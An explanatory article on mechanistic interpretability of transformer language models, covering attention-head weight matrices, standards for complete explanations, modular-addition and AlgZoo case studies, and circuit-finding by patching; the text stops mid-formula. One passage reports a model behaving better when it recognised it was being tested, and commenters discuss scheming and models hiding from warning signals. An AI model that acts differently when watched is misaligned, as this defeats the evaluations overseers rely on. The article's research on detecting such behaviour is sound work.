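# Explaining transformer circuits down to their parameters

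## Attention heads, weight matrices and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to recover the algorithms inside a trained neural network by examining its parts. Most of its work on language models concerns the transformer, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* introduced in 2017. A transformer language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. It does this by arithmetic with a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which change only during training.

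Researchers often explain a behaviour by pointing to a circuit, the part of the model that carries it out. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identifies 26 units called attention heads that GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model OpenAI released in 2019, uses to pick the right one of two names. Such an account describes what each head does but usually explains little about how the weights inside the head do it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) argues that neurons, heads and whole layers do not always correspond to single interpretable computations, so a list of heads may divide the model in the wrong places.

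### One token through GPT-2 small

Given the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 entries. This sentence has 14 tokens, and the model predicts the next one at the position of the last token, "to".

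The embedding matrix $W_E$ has one column of 768 numbers for each vocabulary entry. The model takes the column for "to" and adds another column of 768 numbers that stands for the fourteenth position. Phuong and Hutter (2022) explain in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* that without this second column, attention would treat the text as an unordered bag of words. The sum of the two columns is the starting value, at that position, of the residual stream, which is the running vector that every later layer reads from and adds to.

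Twelve layers follow, each with two parts. The attention layer has 12 heads, which bring in information from earlier positions. The MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It multiplies the 768 numbers by a matrix $W_{in}$ to get 3,072 numbers, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each of these, and multiplies by a second matrix $W_{out}$ to get back to 768. The 3,072 intermediate values are the layer's neurons. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, one whole layer computes

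$$x_i^{mid} = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{12} h(x)_i, \qquad x_i^{new} = x_i^{mid} + \mathrm{MLP}(x_i^{mid}).$$

Both parts only add to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes the stream as a communication channel. A layer "reads" by multiplying the stream by one of the layer's matrices and "writes" by adding its result back in. The paper also points out that rotating the stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. This means that no individual coordinate, such as the 300th of the 768, has special status, and an explanation has to work with directions in the space instead.

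After the last layer the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the stream at "to" into 50,257 scores called logits, one per vocabulary entry. A function called softmax turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum. Since the final stream is a sum, so are the logits. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this out as

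$$\text{logits} = W_U x^{embed} + \sum_{\text{heads}} W_U\, h(x) + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} W_U\, \mathrm{MLP}(x),$$

with every term taken at the last position. This is what allows a researcher to say that one head added so much to the logit for "Mary".

Before each attention layer, each MLP layer and the unembedding, GPT-2 applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the stream's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Elhage and colleagues show that every step except the division can be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices. The division remains as a single factor that varies from one position to the next. In the formulas below, $x$ stands for the stream after layer normalisation, and bias terms (constants that the model adds after a multiplication) are omitted.

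### The four matrices of a head

An attention head has four weight matrices. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, but each head uses only 64 internally (the head dimension).

| Matrix | Shape | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| $W_Q$ (query) | 64 × 768 | $W_Q x_q$, at the position that receives information |
| $W_K$ (key) | 64 × 768 | $W_K x_k$, at each position that might supply it |
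| $W_V$ (value) | 64 × 768 | $W_V x_k$, the content on offer at that position |
| $W_O$ (output) | 768 × 64 | a vector of stream size from the weighted content |

For a receiving position $q$ and a supplying position $k$, the attention score is the dot product of query and key:

$$s_{qk} = (W_Q x_q)^\top (W_K x_k) = x_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_k.$$

The model divides this by the square root of the head dimension, here 8. *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the divisor because dot-product attention without it performed worse than another form of attention when the head dimension was large. Elhage and colleagues omit it from their formulas, which is harmless because $W_Q$ can include a constant factor.

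A softmax over the current and earlier positions then gives the attention pattern:

$$A_{qk} = \frac{\exp(s_{qk}/8)}{\sum_{j \le q} \exp(s_{qj}/8)}.$$

Later positions get no weight, because the model must not use the text it is predicting. Suppose that for the query at "to" the scaled score is 3 at "Mary", 1 at the first "John", and very low everywhere else. The attention weights are then about 0.88 and 0.12. If both scores were higher by 10, the weights would be the same, since softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A large score therefore means little without the other scores for the same query.

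Finally the head adds up the content from all these positions, each in proportion to its attention weight, and writes the result into the stream:

$$h(x)_q = \sum_{k \le q} A_{qk}\, W_O W_V\, x_k.$$

Textbooks describe this step as stacking the results of all 12 heads and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into 12 blocks, one per head, and show that multiplying each head's result by its own block and adding the products gives the same output. Each head can therefore be treated as a separate contributor.

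### The QK and OV circuits

In these formulas the four matrices appear only in pairs. Elhage and colleagues gave each pair a name:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it writes when it attends there. To show that the two can be studied separately, Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which one runs the model once to record the attention patterns, then runs it again with those patterns frozen. In the second run each head only multiplies and adds, so in a model without MLP layers the logits become a linear function of the input tokens (again setting layer normalisation aside).

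Both products are 768 × 768 matrices, but neither can be an arbitrary one. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its output can take. $W_V$ squeezes 768 numbers into 64, and nothing $W_O$ does afterwards can restore what was lost, so the output of $W_{OV}$ has at most 64 independent directions. Writing out the product gives the same answer:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} o_i v_i^\top,$$

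where $o_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_O$ and $v_i^\top$ the $i$-th row of $W_V$. Each term is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row. Applied to a vector $x$, it gives $o_i (v_i^\top x)$: it measures how far $x$ points along $v_i$ and writes that amount along $o_i$. With $o = (1, 2)$ and $v = (3, 4)$, for instance, the matrix has rows $(3, 4)$ and $(6, 8)$, and the second is just twice the first. A sum of 64 such matrices has rank 64 at most. The same argument covers $W_{QK}$, with the rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ as the pairs. So in a stream of 768 dimensions there are at least 704 independent directions that a head's OV circuit ignores completely.

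The 64 terms are not unique, however. For any invertible 64 × 64 matrix $M$, replacing $W_V$ by $M W_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_O M^{-1}$ can change every entry of both matrices, but it leaves their product, and therefore the head's output, unchanged. A single entry of $W_V$ thus has no meaning on its own. An explanation of a head's weights has to be about the products, or about a way of splitting them that is justified by more than the order in which the numbers are stored.

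Elhage and colleagues also use "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" for the products extended to the vocabulary, $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$ and $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, which have a row and a column for every token, or about 2.5 billion entries each. From here on, the two names mean the 768 × 768 products. Papers also differ in layout. Ferrando and colleagues treat vectors as rows and Wang and colleagues store the matrices transposed, so both write $W_Q W_K^\top$ for the same quantity that is written $W_Q^\top W_K$ here.

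Both the QK and OV halves of a head need explaining at the level of weights. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the OV half opaque and the QK half "already legible", because anyone can plot an attention pattern and read it. Attention patterns are readable, but a plotted pattern only shows where the head attended on one input, not which directions in $W_{QK}$ produced the high score.

### How many numbers one head contains

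Each of the four matrices has 768 × 64 entries, so one head of GPT-2 small has 4 × 768 × 64 = 196,608 weights, excluding biases. The model's 144 heads have 28,311,552 weights in total, and its MLP layers have twice as many, 56,623,104. The heads and MLP layers together have 84,934,656 weights, which matches the figure in the model configuration printed in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026). *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) reports 124,439,808 parameters for the full model. Nearly all of the additional parameters are in the embedding matrices.

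One head thus contains about 0.23% of the weights in the layers. "This head copies names" summarizes nearly two hundred thousand numbers in four words. The summary can correctly describe what the head does on sentences with names and still leave much unexplained, such as which directions $W_V$ reads when the token is a name, or whether the head's remaining directions serve an unrelated purpose on other text.

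### Activations, features and ablations

Those 196,608 weights are parameters. An activation is a number or vector that the model computes while it processes a particular input. On the 14-token sentence, one head computes 14 queries, 14 keys and 14 values of 64 numbers each, and 105 attention weights. A different sentence gives different activations from the same parameters. In the notation above, $x$ and $A$ are activations and $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are parameters. A good description of the activations can fail to explain the parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues criticize methods that fit simpler functions to a model's activations for this reason. They credit these methods with advancing our understanding of what the model represents, but find it hard to relate the results to the parameters that do the computing.

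A feature is a direction in activation space, or a learned unit, that researchers take to represent one property of the input. For example, the stream might be large along one direction whenever the current token is a person's name. Models appear to use more features than they have dimensions, which forces the features to overlap. This is called superposition. If three features in a plane sit at 120 degrees to one another, writing the first at strength 1 produces a false reading of −0.5 on each of the others. The usual transformer shape encourages such overlap. In GPT-2 small, the 3,072 neurons of a single MLP layer all read from and write to a stream of 768 dimensions.

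Wang and colleagues define a circuit by treating the model as a computational graph, whose nodes are parts such as heads and neurons and whose edges are the connections between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. A small example is a head that attends to the previous token together with a later head that uses what the earlier one wrote. (The "circuit" in "QK circuit" is a narrower use of the word, for a matrix product inside one head.)

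Researchers usually test whether a part belongs to a circuit by ablation, which means removing the part, or replacing its activation with an uninformative value, and seeing what changes. For example, they can set a head's output to zero and check whether the model still predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, possibly because later parts of the model depend on the head's average output. They instead used the head's average output over similar sentences with other names, which removes information about which name appeared but keeps the information that it was a name.

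To say how much an ablation changed, researchers need a measure, and two are common. Cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.5 and "Mary" is correct, the loss is 0.69 with natural logarithms. KL divergence compares two whole distributions, $P$ from the original model and $Q$ from the altered one:

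$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

Cross-entropy loss and KL divergence can lead to different conclusions about an ablation. Suppose the original model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "Mary", 0.3 to "John" and 0.2 to "the", and an ablation changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The cross-entropy loss on "Mary" stays at 0.69, but the KL divergence is about 0.19 because the ablation shifted probability between the two wrong answers. Requiring an explanation to match only the loss can therefore miss shifts that requiring it to match the full distribution would catch.

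A head-level circuit, one whose smallest parts are whole heads, can score well on both measures without explaining how any head works internally, since neither measure tests that. It identifies which heads matter for a behaviour and what each of them does. A parameter-level explanation also has to show how the weights in those heads do it: which directions $W_{QK}$ matches to produce the attention, which directions $W_{OV}$ reads and writes, and why those weights together raise the probability of "Mary" over "John".

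## What a finished parameter-level explanation must contain

How much an explanation reveals depends partly on its grain, the size of the smallest part it describes. Research on transformers uses four grains, which suit different questions.

| Smallest part | Question it answers | Example: a head that copies "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attention head | Which parts produce the behaviour, and between which positions do they move information? | The head attends from "to" to "Mary" and raises the logit for "Mary" |
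| Direction inside a head | What makes the head attend there, and what does it copy? | The directions that $W_{QK}$ matches, and those that $W_{OV}$ reads and writes |
| Learned feature or parameter component | What does the model represent or compute repeatedly, wherever in the weights that happens? | A piece of the weights that handles names, possibly spread over several heads |
| Single matrix entry | Which number multiplies which? | The weight between one coordinate of the stream and one neuron |

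A single entry of $W_V$ has no meaning on its own, so individual entries of a weight matrix are worth interpreting only where something fixes the axes. In an MLP layer, the nonlinear function fixes them because it acts on each neuron separately. Sparsity can also fix them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which almost every weight is exactly zero. Rotating the residual stream of such a model would make many of the zeros nonzero, so the stream's coordinates are no longer arbitrary.

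### Four standards of completeness

The grain determines how small the parts of an explanation are, but not when the explanation is finished. By one standard, it is finished when it gives an algorithm equivalent to the model's own from input to output. The researcher writes down a procedure a person could follow and matches each step to a quantity inside the model. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, pursued this standard on a small transformer that adds numbers.

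Gao and colleagues aim for a drawing that omits no node or edge. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one coordinate at which a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero matrix entry. Their drawing of how a model closes a quoted string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it is complete for that task only. They test it by freezing every node outside the drawing at its average value over the pretraining data.

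Bushnaq and colleagues want an account of all the weights. They split the weights into parameter components, which should have four properties:

- **Parameter-faithful:** the components add up to the model's weights.
- **Minimal:** as few components as possible matter for the output on any one input.
- **Mechanistically faithful:** any subset that includes the components that matter is enough to compute the output.
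- **Simple:** each component involves as little computational machinery as possible.

They encode these four properties in their training losses and present their components as a basis for further analysis. Even when a split has all four properties, a researcher still has to work out what each component does.

Another approach is to judge an explanation by its total length, including any corrections it needs to reproduce the model's behaviour. *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny models from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), came with a related standard measured in bits. ARC treats an explanation as a mechanistic estimate, which is an estimate of the model's accuracy deduced from the model's structure rather than measured on sample inputs. Unlike a formal proof, the estimate carries no guarantee.

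ARC then adds up two kinds of surprise. The first comes from checks along the way, where a yes-or-no check that was equally likely to go either way adds one bit. The second is the surprise that remains about the accuracy once the estimate is known. ARC considers a model fully understood when this total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. Selecting one candidate out of $2^n$ takes $n$ bits, and the bits of optimisation can't exceed the size of the weights in bits.

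### How an explanation can meet one standard and fail another

Consider a network with two inputs, both zero or greater, and two neurons:

$$n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2), \qquad y = n_1 + n_2.$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output $y$ is always the larger input. On the input (5, 2) the neurons have values 3 and 2, and on (2, 5) they have values 0 and 5.

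Suppose a researcher explains this network as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$. The formula gives the correct output on every input, but it describes a different algorithm from the one the network uses. On (2, 5), it predicts neuron values of 3 and 2, while the real values are 0 and 5.

A complete drawing of the network has five edges, one for each nonzero weight. To see that the output is the larger input, the reader also needs the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + b = \max(a,b)$, which is easy enough to spot with five edges. A similar drawing of the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small would also be complete, but it would have about 85 million edges and be no shorter than the model.

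The weights also split into two components, one per neuron, that add up to the original. On (2, 5), removing all or part of the component for $n_1$ leaves the output at 5, so that component is not needed on that input. Putting half of every weight into each of two identical components also adds up to the original, but the network then needs both components on every input except (0, 0). For example, removing one changes the output on (5, 2) from 5 to 1.25. The half-and-half split is therefore parameter-faithful but not minimal.

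### A transformer that adds modulo 113

Nanda and colleagues came close to finding an equivalent algorithm for a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The model reads $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and gives its answer at the equals sign. It has a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads, 512 neurons and no layer normalisation. These dimensions imply about 227,000 weights, slightly more than a single head of GPT-2 small.

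The model adds numbers modulo 113 by adding angles. For a frequency $k$, it represents the number $a$ by the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Numbers that differ by a multiple of 113 have angles that differ by whole turns, so they point the same way. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, which leaves a remainder of 37 when divided by 113. At $k = 14$, the angle for 150 is about 18.584 turns and the angle for 37 is about 4.584 turns, a difference of 14 whole turns.

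The embedding matrix supplies the sines and cosines of these angles. After a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, $W_E$ has sizeable components at only six frequencies. Later parts of the model make significant use of five: $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two numbers. If $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ are the two angles, the combination follows the standard identities

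$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta, \qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

Two of the heads approximately compute degree-two polynomials in the sines and cosines of one frequency, which include products of these terms. The other two heads increase the size of the embeddings in the residual stream. Most neurons also follow a degree-two polynomial at a single frequency.

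To see how the model reads off the answer, Nanda and colleagues multiplied two weight matrices together. The product $W_L = W_U W_{out}$ takes the 512 neurons directly to the logits, and it is very nearly a sum of ten rank-one matrices:

$$W_L \approx \sum_k \left( \cos(w_k)\, u_k^\top + \sin(w_k)\, v_k^\top \right).$$

Here $\cos(w_k)$ stands for a column whose entry for each possible answer $c$ is $\cos(w_k c)$, and likewise for the sine. The vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$ are directions in the space of neurons. Measuring the neurons along $u_k$ gives roughly a multiple of $\cos(w_k(a+b))$, and along $v_k$ a multiple of $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. The contribution of frequency $k$ to the logit for $c$ is therefore proportional to

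$$\cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c) = \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

which is largest when $c$ is the correct answer.

A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. In the example, at $k = 14$ the correct answer 37 scores 1 and the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. With all five frequencies at equal strength, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores only about 1.4, because the waves line up at 37 and partly cancel elsewhere.

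Several checks support this account. The ten rank-one terms reproduce $W_L$ with an error below 0.55% of the matrix's norm. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the part of the neuron activations that lies along the ten directions, the loss fell by half, from about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $1.19 \times 10^{-7}$. When they removed only that part, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than guessing uniformly among the 113 answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while removing other frequencies did not.

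The abstract of "Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" describes the algorithm as fully reverse engineered, but parts of the account are approximate. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a polynomial at one frequency explains more than 85% of the variance, and the other 79 fit less well. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits. The polynomials are also fitted to the neurons' activations, and a good fit does not show how $W_{in}$ and the ReLU produce the products.

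Replacing the logits with the five-cosine formula lowered the loss to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$. This is good evidence that the formula captures what makes the model accurate. It also means the formula describes a cleaner algorithm than the one the model runs, so the two are not strictly equivalent.

The explanation also helped explain grokking, a delayed jump in which the model fits its training examples early but gets unseen sums right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss with only the five frequencies left in the logits, and it began to fall well before the jump. The rotation algorithm formed between roughly passes 1,400 and 9,400. The jump came afterwards, as weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights, removed what the model had memorised.

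Other models trained on the same task may use a different algorithm. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) cites work by Zhong and colleagues, who named the rotation method "clock", found models that use an alternative they called "pizza", and showed that a model can represent several algorithms in parallel. As in the two-neuron example, correct answers on every sum are therefore not enough to identify the algorithm.

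An explanation may also look long only because the researcher has written it in the wrong coordinates. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other group operations, notes that ordinary Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 113. Under the Fourier transform suited to addition, multiplication models seem to use all frequencies at once, and earlier work had suggested a less interpretable algorithm. Under the transform suited to multiplication, the embedding becomes sparse. Every nonzero number modulo 113 is a power of some fixed number $g$, and $g^i \cdot g^j = g^{i+j}$, so the model can multiply by adding exponents.

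### What remains unexplained at 432 parameters

ARC released AlgZoo in January 2026 as a set of test cases for full understanding. Its models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The family that ARC has studied longest consists of recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one number at a time and update a hidden state. Their task is to give the position of the second-largest number. A model with $d$ hidden neurons and a sequence of length $n$ computes

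$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t), \qquad \text{logits} = W^{oh} h_n.$$

| Hidden neurons | Sequence length | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | Fully understood |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less fully understood |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Not fully understood |

For the 10-parameter model, ARC deduced the error rate from the weights. The difference between the two logits has the form $a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$, with different positive coefficients in each of six regions of the plane. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the model answers correctly. In the other two, the coefficients agree to about one part in $2^{11}$, so the model's decision boundary lies slightly off the line $x_0 = x_1$. The model errs on inputs between the boundary and that line, which gives a predicted error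 rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Reaching that precision by sampling would take tens of thousands of inputs.

The surprise totals about 40 bits. ARC counts 14 for the signs of the ten parameters and the sizes of four of them, 4 for comparing coefficients in the four easy regions, and about 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the model. But the method is close to brute force, and the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. ARC already had to exploit approximate symmetries to limit the number of checks for the 32-parameter model.

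In the 432-parameter model, ARC instead found individual neurons with meaningful roles. Neuron 2 tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent one. Neuron 4 holds how much the most recent number raised that maximum. Neurons 1, 6 and 7 build on these two. At the end of the sequence, for example, neuron 6 holds the maximum of all the numbers except the second-to-last, minus the last number. ARC derived these descriptions from the weights, using the identity behind the two-neuron example. Such "leave-one-out" maxima suit the task because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the new maximum. ARC used this idea to build by hand a model with 22 hidden neurons that reaches 99% accuracy.

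These descriptions cover 5 of the 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the handmade model. The descriptions are also approximate, and ARC has not worked out how their errors build up. As a result, it cannot yet estimate the 95.3% accuracy as well as random sampling does with the same computation. ARC would consider such an estimate a major research breakthrough, and it regards full understanding, in its bit-counting sense, as harder still.

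The addition model has roughly 500 times as many weights, yet seems much better understood. One reason is that modular addition has a compact description in terms of waves, and the model uses it. Another is that the explanations are held to different standards. Nanda and colleagues checked theirs by replacing parts of the model and measuring the loss on actual sums, whereas ARC wants to deduce the accuracy from the structure. ARC mentions modular addition among earlier attempts at full understanding, but by its own stricter standard, it does not think the field is close to fully understanding the AlgZoo models.

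### Whether full understanding is worth pursuing

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), which Leo Gao of OpenAI describes as his personal opinion, argues for attempting a full mechanistic explanation. Gao compares partial methods to debugging with print statements, where each experiment yields a few possibly misleading bits of information. He compares understanding the mechanism to using a proper debugger, and thinks it helps most when behaviour cannot distinguish between hypotheses, such as whether a model is scheming. He also expects this understanding to carry over better to future systems that differ from current ones.

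Gao thinks researchers can measure progress towards this goal even without precisely defining full understanding. They can replace activations with values predicted from an explanation, or ablate everything outside a circuit, and see how much performance drops. He says every technique currently scores zero on the strictest of these metrics, so researchers use weaker ones and can move to stricter ones as methods improve. He points out that the 2022 circuit for choosing between two names contained over two dozen whole heads, and that the work did not try to explain the MLP layers. His group's sparse models handle roughly as complex behaviours with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because his group trained new models to be interpretable instead of explaining an existing one.

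Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition work, has moved away from the field's most ambitious vision, which the interviewer Robert Wiblin reports he considers "probably dead". In his 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described his team's turn towards work that researchers can validate on today's models. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), which Nanda wrote with his team, makes the case more fully.

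The team had been disappointed by progress on complete reverse engineering, including its own. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of features from a model's activations, and saw no sign that their approximation error would go away. Models also compensate when researchers remove a part, which makes ablations hard to interpret. Inherently interpretable models looked too expensive to use at the frontier. The team does not rule out success, and calls ambitious reverse engineering one bet among several.

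The two sides differ most clearly on how to measure progress. Gao wants stricter tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Google DeepMind wants to judge ambitious work by its results on practical tasks, and questions what anyone learns when approximation error falls but stays above zero. Its main example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. The model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers needed very little understanding of how the model worked to raise the rate to about 8%. They used a single pair of contrasting prompts to obtain a direction associated with being tested, then subtracted it from the model's activations.

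A commenter on Gao's essay argued that full human understanding is unattainable because models absorb too much of the world's detail for one person to hold. Even a perfect answer to a single question would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. Another commenter defended the ambitious approach, arguing that training or selecting against a partial warning signal favors models that hide what the signal detects. A commenter on the DeepMind essay objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of the most important scientific breakthroughs. The DeepMind team accepts that curiosity-driven work may produce the largest discoveries, and reports internal disagreement about how much of it to do.

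AlgZoo gives the pragmatic side its most concrete support, since a model with 432 parameters is still too large to explain to ARC's standard. ARC instead concludes that the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, and should expect to master those before language models. The Sonnet 4.5 case shows that a crude intervention can be useful even when its effect isn't fully understood. DeepMind notes that the subtracted direction might have contained concepts related to misalignment, so that removing it caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, though the team doubts this happened. Checking this from the weights would require knowing which other parts of the model use that direction, which is far beyond what anyone can currently work out for a model of that size.

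## Finding a circuit of attention heads, and what it leaves unexplained

Researchers usually begin at the coarsest level, by asking which heads a behaviour depends on. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a workflow that several earlier projects had followed. The researcher picks a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicit it and a metric, and divides the model into units such as heads and MLP layers. The researcher then runs a long series of experiments, replacing activations and discarding the units that make little difference.

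### Patching activations and paths

For the sentence about Mary and John, the usual metric is the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A difference of 3 means the model gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability of "John".

The researcher pairs each prompt with a corrupted version that has the same structure but lacks the information under study. Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so the prompt doesn't indicate whether Alice or Peter is the answer.

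In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the clean prompt while overwriting one head's output with the saved value. If the logit difference drops sharply, the head was carrying information that differs between the two prompts. The researcher can also patch one clean activation into a corrupted run to see whether it is enough to restore the right answer.

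The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can show. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that track the language. Zeroing a head would not separate these two roles. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the metric or the method of corruption could also lead to different interpretations.

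A head can affect the logits directly or by changing what a later head does, and activation patching mixes these effects. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate one route from a sending head to a receiver, such as a later head's query or the final residual stream. It takes four runs:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt and save the activations.
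3. Run the clean prompt again, giving the sending head its corrupted output and holding every other head at its clean output. Record what the receiver would compute.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, setting only the receiver to the recorded value and letting everything after it respond.

The MLP layers respond normally in the third run, so a "direct" path can pass through them but not through another head. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends the method to any number of paths.

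Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It works backwards from the output, replaces each connection's value with the one from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the connection if the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a chosen threshold. On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand. But its results depended heavily on the corrupted prompts, and it has to run the model separately for every connection.

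Attribution patching is faster because it uses the gradient of the metric to estimate the effect of every patch at once. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) says this takes two forward passes and one backward pass. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies the method to connections and keeps those with the highest scores. The estimate fails if the metric is KL divergence from the intact model, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero before any patch, so its gradient is also zero. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out that automated methods also leave the researcher to work out what the parts they find do.

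### The circuit for choosing between two names

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand in 2022. To their knowledge, their work was then the largest end-to-end attempt to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour in a language model. The task, indirect object identification, is to name the person who receives something. On 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

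They worked backwards from the logits. Path patching to the final residual stream identified three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, that strongly push the model towards the right name. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. At the last position, "to", these name mover heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on "Mary", and their output raises the logit of "Mary". Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names but lower the logit of the name they attend to.

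Next, Wang and colleagues looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries. They found four and called them S-inhibition heads, because these heads reduce attention to the subject, "John". The S-inhibition heads attend from the token "to" to the second "John", but supply information about the position of the first "John". By patching paths into these heads' values, the researchers found earlier heads that detect the repeated name. Some attend from the second "John" to the first. Others, called induction heads, attend to the token after the first "John", which is "went", because a previous token head has stored information there that "John" came just before.

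| Class | Heads | Active at | Main role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal the repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Attend to "went" and signal the repeat |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
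| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Compensate when the name movers are missing |

The full paper by Wang and colleagues lists 26 heads across the classes, but their shorter abstract on the NeurIPS conference site gives 28.

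Wang and colleagues tested the circuit against three criteria, using average outputs for the heads outside it and leaving the MLP layers alone. Faithfulness compares the circuit with the whole model. The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 lower, so it kept 87% of the original. (A different kind of ablation can give a different score.)

Completeness requires the two to stay similar after the same damage. If $F$ is the average logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the model and $K$ any set of heads in the circuit, then

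$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

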